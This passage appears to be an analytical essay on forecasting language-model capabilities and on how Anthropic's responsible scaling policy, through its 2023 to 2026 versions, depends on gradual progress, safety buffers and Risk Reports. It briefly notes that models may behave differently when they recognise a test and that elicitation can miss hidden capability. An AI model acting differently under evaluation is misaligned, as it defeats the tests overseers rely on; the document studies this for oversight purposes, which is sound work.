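One way to get more data is to combine families of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard benchmarks and found that three numbers captured about 97 per cent of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent. Within a family, this number rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute.

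They used the three numbers to predict performance on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities. For two language tasks, they fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the performance of 30 stronger ones. For two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that because too many of the weaker models were already near perfect. The typical error (root mean squared error) was about 6 percentage points on the language tasks and 10 to 11 on arithmetic. Predictions from training compute alone had errors of 11 to 35 points. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions were still accurate.

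This is good evidence that supposedly emergent abilities follow a pattern. The method is less useful before a training run, because its inputs are the new model's own scores on other benchmarks. Developers can estimate those scores from compute when they are making a bigger version of an existing model, but with less confidence when they are using a new training method. The weaker models also had to score slightly above chance on the task, so the method can be used to forecast how a rise will continue, but not when it will begin.

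Snell and colleagues tackled the case in which every available model is still at chance. Fine-tuning a small model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss than it otherwise would, so weaker models can show it, and more examples move the point further. The researchers fine-tuned unfinished versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted

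E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears and k, a and C are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gave a forecast for ordinary models without fine-tuning, which they checked against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On all four benchmarks the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true loss, though an error of that size is not trivial. On MMLU it worked for models with up to 4.3 times the compute of those used to make the forecast. The figure was 3.9 times on school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on the other two benchmarks. A separate forecast for a hard programming benchmark was that Llama 2 would have to improve by about 0.15 nats, which meant growing from 70 billion to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check that forecast, because no Llama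 2 models that large exist. For comparison, OpenAI reported predicting some of GPT-4's coding results from models with a thousandth of the compute, but those small models could already do part of the task.

To forecast a dangerous capability with the fine-tuning method, developers would need examples of the dangerous task, such as working attacks, and would have to teach small models to do it. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be less informative about agents, which have to combine many skills.

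*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) looks for warnings within a single training run. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, and tracked a simple internal mechanism that forms before they can copy repeated patterns. The mechanism appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, about 15 per cent of the run. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the time the ability appeared for all 15 models held back for testing. But when Howe changed the artificial language so that the mechanism was useful for something else, the mechanism gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn to copy. Combining it with a second signal removed the false alarms. A developer could use this approach to decide when to stop and test, but only if someone already knew which mechanism came before the dangerous ability.

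### Forecasts from the calendar

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outside forecasters often use release dates instead. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. They divided the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next. The best method estimated general ability from the release date, then the benchmark score from general ability. Its typical error for the leading models was 8.2 percentage points. Starting from training compute instead gave an error of 10.5 points, perhaps because the date also reflects better training methods.

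These back-tests give only limited support to the forecasts in the paper's title. Some looked only two months ahead, and they covered tests such as science questions and mathematics, not work by agents. The researchers then applied a similar method, which had an error of 9.5 points, to agent benchmarks. Elicitation could affect scores by more than the forecasting error. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent with their simple tools and 62 per cent with the best public ones.

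In one forecast, Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90 per cent on Cybench, a set of 40 professional security challenges, in December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 and, according to Epoch, essentially saturates Cybench. The result came about eight months before their best guess, at the start of the interval. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out gains from longer reasoning.

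The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids one problem with single benchmarks, which is that models soon reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise, and σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, GPT-2 and GPT-5 can have places on the same scale without ever taking the same test.

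The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. As a worst-case check, Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. In simulations, they usually detected a doubling in speed within two to three months, but they also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

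The same data are also relevant to compute thresholds. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. A forecaster can therefore be roughly right about the trend and still have little idea where to set a compute threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before others had a similarly skilled model. This was a rare chance to compare a trend with a capability that a developer considered dangerous. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like its general one and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was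 about 3 months ahead.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and Epoch considers the advance there clear. It is much less sure of an advance in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked software library, and raised four false alarms.

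People who think capabilities are predictable can point out that hacking ability had been rising for over a year, and that anyone following the trend would have expected this level by about November 2026, so it came only seven months early. Their opponents can answer that defenders need those months to patch software. Seven months of progress is also nearly half of a trend that covers only about fifteen months. And nobody had a trend for finding flaws, because models were already scoring at or near the maximum on every benchmark of that skill.

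The comparison also makes forecasting look easier than it would have been in advance. Epoch made it in June, partly with new benchmarks hard enough to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on many older benchmarks. An early version of Mythos Preview had been about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, and the version released in April was much better. Anthropic's safety buffer has to allow for such gains between one test and the next.

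A trend over calendar time also only estimates when somebody will have a model of a certain strength, while a developer needs to know before training what one particular run, with its own compute, data and methods, will produce. If Mythos Preview used far more compute than earlier models, it could be 7 months ahead of the trend and still be exactly as strong as a forecast from its training plan would have predicted. If it used an ordinary amount, that forecast might have missed too. Epoch's graph shows scores and release dates, so it doesn't show which is true. Anthropic could try to find out by predicting Mythos Preview's hacking scores from its own smaller models and the plan for the run.

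## How safety testing and responsible scaling policies depend on gradual progress

A developer who cannot forecast what a training run will produce can still train the model and test it. Testing appeals to people who distrust forecasts because it requires no extrapolation from smaller models. But companies test at intervals, so they still rely on a forecast that no ability will go from undetectable to dangerous between one test and the next.

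### What tests can miss

Evaluators can test only for dangers that someone has thought of. Anthropic (2023) was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP), which links safeguards to what models can do. It did not expect its tests to be comprehensive, and began with the catastrophes that it knew how to test for and that seemed likely to become possible first. Even for a familiar danger, a policy may not say what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), listed cyberattacks for further assessment but set no such level for hacking. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the third version, from February 2026, left cyberattacks out. Two months later Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

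Elicitation can also miss some of what a model can do. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse a question it could have answered, so evaluators need to test a version without that training. An attacker who steals the model can fine-tune it, give it tools and keep trying for months. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic allows a margin for such improvements but calls them very difficult to estimate. In 2023 it acknowledged that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its safety case, along with the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

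Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests during training because testing only just before release could reveal dangerous abilities late. But unfinished models are harder to test because they have not had the later training that makes some abilities easy to see.

### The 4x interval and the 6x buffer

Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or achieved a 50 per cent success rate on tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outran the security measures protecting it.

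To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice a dangerous ability before a model fully had it. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the compute it would have needed to reach the same level without better training methods, and estimated this from measures such as loss. It would test models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A model was supposed to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, which left a safety buffer.

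Let W be the effective compute at which a model first triggers the warning, so that danger begins at 6W. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just short of W and finds nothing. The next test, at almost 4W, triggers the warning with a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 to spare. More generally, if tests are a factor of k apart and the buffer is a factor of b, the worst-case margin is b/k. If b is smaller than k, a model can become dangerous before anyone tests it again.

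The margin also has to cover testing time, because Anthropic planned to continue training during the tests. If a run takes 30 days to go from W to 4W at a steady rate, it takes only another 20 to reach 6W. A multiple-choice test fits easily into 20 days, but a trial with human participants, such as RAND's on bioweapons planning, takes longer. If a model triggered the warning before ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would pause and investigate. If it found that the model had already passed the danger level, it would lock down the model's weights (the learned parameters) and executives would decide whether to delete them.

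All of this assumes that abilities grow gradually enough for the buffer to really be sixfold. Suppose that a skill is undetectable when a model is tested at effective compute C, and becomes dangerous at 3C. By the next test, at 4C, the model is already dangerous. The true buffer was less than threefold, but nobody could have known this at the first test, because scores at C were no better than chance. The jump in GPT-3's ability to add happened somewhere within a thirteenfold rise in compute, so we can't tell from it whether a sixfold buffer would have held.

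Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing more often, and Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might require a test at every twofold rise. They can also choose an easier warning test. Following Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scoring, they could count the correct steps of a cyberattack instead of complete attacks, if the steps are known. But a test that is too easy can delay training. Under the 2023 policy, if a warning came more than sixfold too early and the model was not close to dangerous, Anthropic would write new tests before it resumed training. It therefore needed a fairly good estimate of the buffer, neither much too small nor much too large.

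### What Anthropic found after a year

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its responsible scaling policy, and in October 2024 it used the log to review the policy's first year. It reported four shortfalls, including finishing one round of tests three days late and changing its autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests also left out basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, although Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

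The remaining shortfall was that, in one domain it did not name, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish a sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

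Anthropic could not measure the buffer, so it relied on gradual progress instead. This was reasonable in 2024, because overall benchmark scores were following trends fairly closely. It is weaker as a general defence, because a single dangerous capability may not follow the overall trend. A record of smooth progress also covers only the abilities the company measured, in models it had already trained.

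Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same day, dropped the sixfold buffer because, Anthropic said, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. The new version kept the fourfold rise as a trigger for full testing but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

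The new version also replaced preset tests with a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The case had to cover the likely threats, the test results, the quality of elicitation, and an informal forecast of how much scores would rise with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of testing. If Anthropic could not make the case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This is safer than relying on a buffer of unknown size, because uncertainty now leads to more safeguards. But the case still includes a forecast, and Anthropic described the methods for making one as open research questions.

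One threshold concerned models that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate AI progress. To rule this out, the company planned to test models on easier work, software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This test also assumes gradual progress, because it works only if models learn the easier tasks well before the harder ones. Version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025, split the threshold into two levels and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

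In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. It no longer sets fixed safety levels for future models. It recommends that, at each threshold, a developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also replaced its two research thresholds with one, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

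Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks, including any that the company uses for large-scale autonomous research, so they partly fill the gap left by pre-release tests.

Forecasting was only one reason for the rewrite. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every developer, and if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. According to Williams and Freund, another reason was that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could mean costly safeguards or a pause. The collective action problem would exist even if forecasts were perfect, so the rewrite alone is not evidence that forecasting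 had failed.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They had already doubted that it would pause, and since 2024 the policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. On balance they preferred an honest policy to promises that the company would not keep, and they welcomed the Risk Reports. But they pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model crossed the lower research threshold. The new policy only recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument, at a higher threshold.

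In a written argument, a company can account for evidence that nobody anticipated, but it can also decide what counts as good enough after it has seen the results. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

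### A threshold that a forecast can meet

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the research threshold referred to the rate of progress in capabilities, which does not necessarily double when researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, power to request outside reviews. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

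Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the research threshold again. Anthropic can now meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

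Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, which together multiply effective compute by 9. A year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

In 2024 Anthropic had dropped the sixfold buffer because its forecasts were too poor, yet now a forecast alone could meet a threshold. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because overall progress is easier to forecast than the point at which one ability becomes dangerous. The errors also have different consequences. If Anthropic wrongly expects an acceleration, it takes precautions too early, whereas if it overestimates a buffer, it may train a dangerous model without noticing.

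Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than twofold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by then, so they were little help in judging how far away the threshold was. The private version of the report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed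 the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", as Zinner quotes it. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the announcement concerned the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expects or when.

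METR had published its own assessment five days before the filing. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

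| Measurement | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

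These figures are better evidence of a real acceleration than of a doubling. The 95 per cent interval includes rates well below two, and some ways of analysing the data show hardly any speed-up. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to open-ended research, and outsiders cannot examine the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its decision.

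The policy does not require Anthropic to pause when a model meets the threshold. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold. The company promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

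In August, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's November announcement is some evidence against this, though it committed the company to much less than a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

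Faster progress also leaves less time between a warning and a danger. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the worst-case margin of 1.5 under the 2023 protocol lasts about two months. At 81-fold a year, it lasts about one month. Risk Reports can be six months apart, and in six months at the faster rate, effective compute grows ninefold, which exceeds the old sixfold buffer. Anthropic also publishes analyses between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. But to speed up its testing in time, it would have to notice that progress had accelerated, and in its filings that November it acknowledged that it had previously recognised such an acceleration only afterwards.
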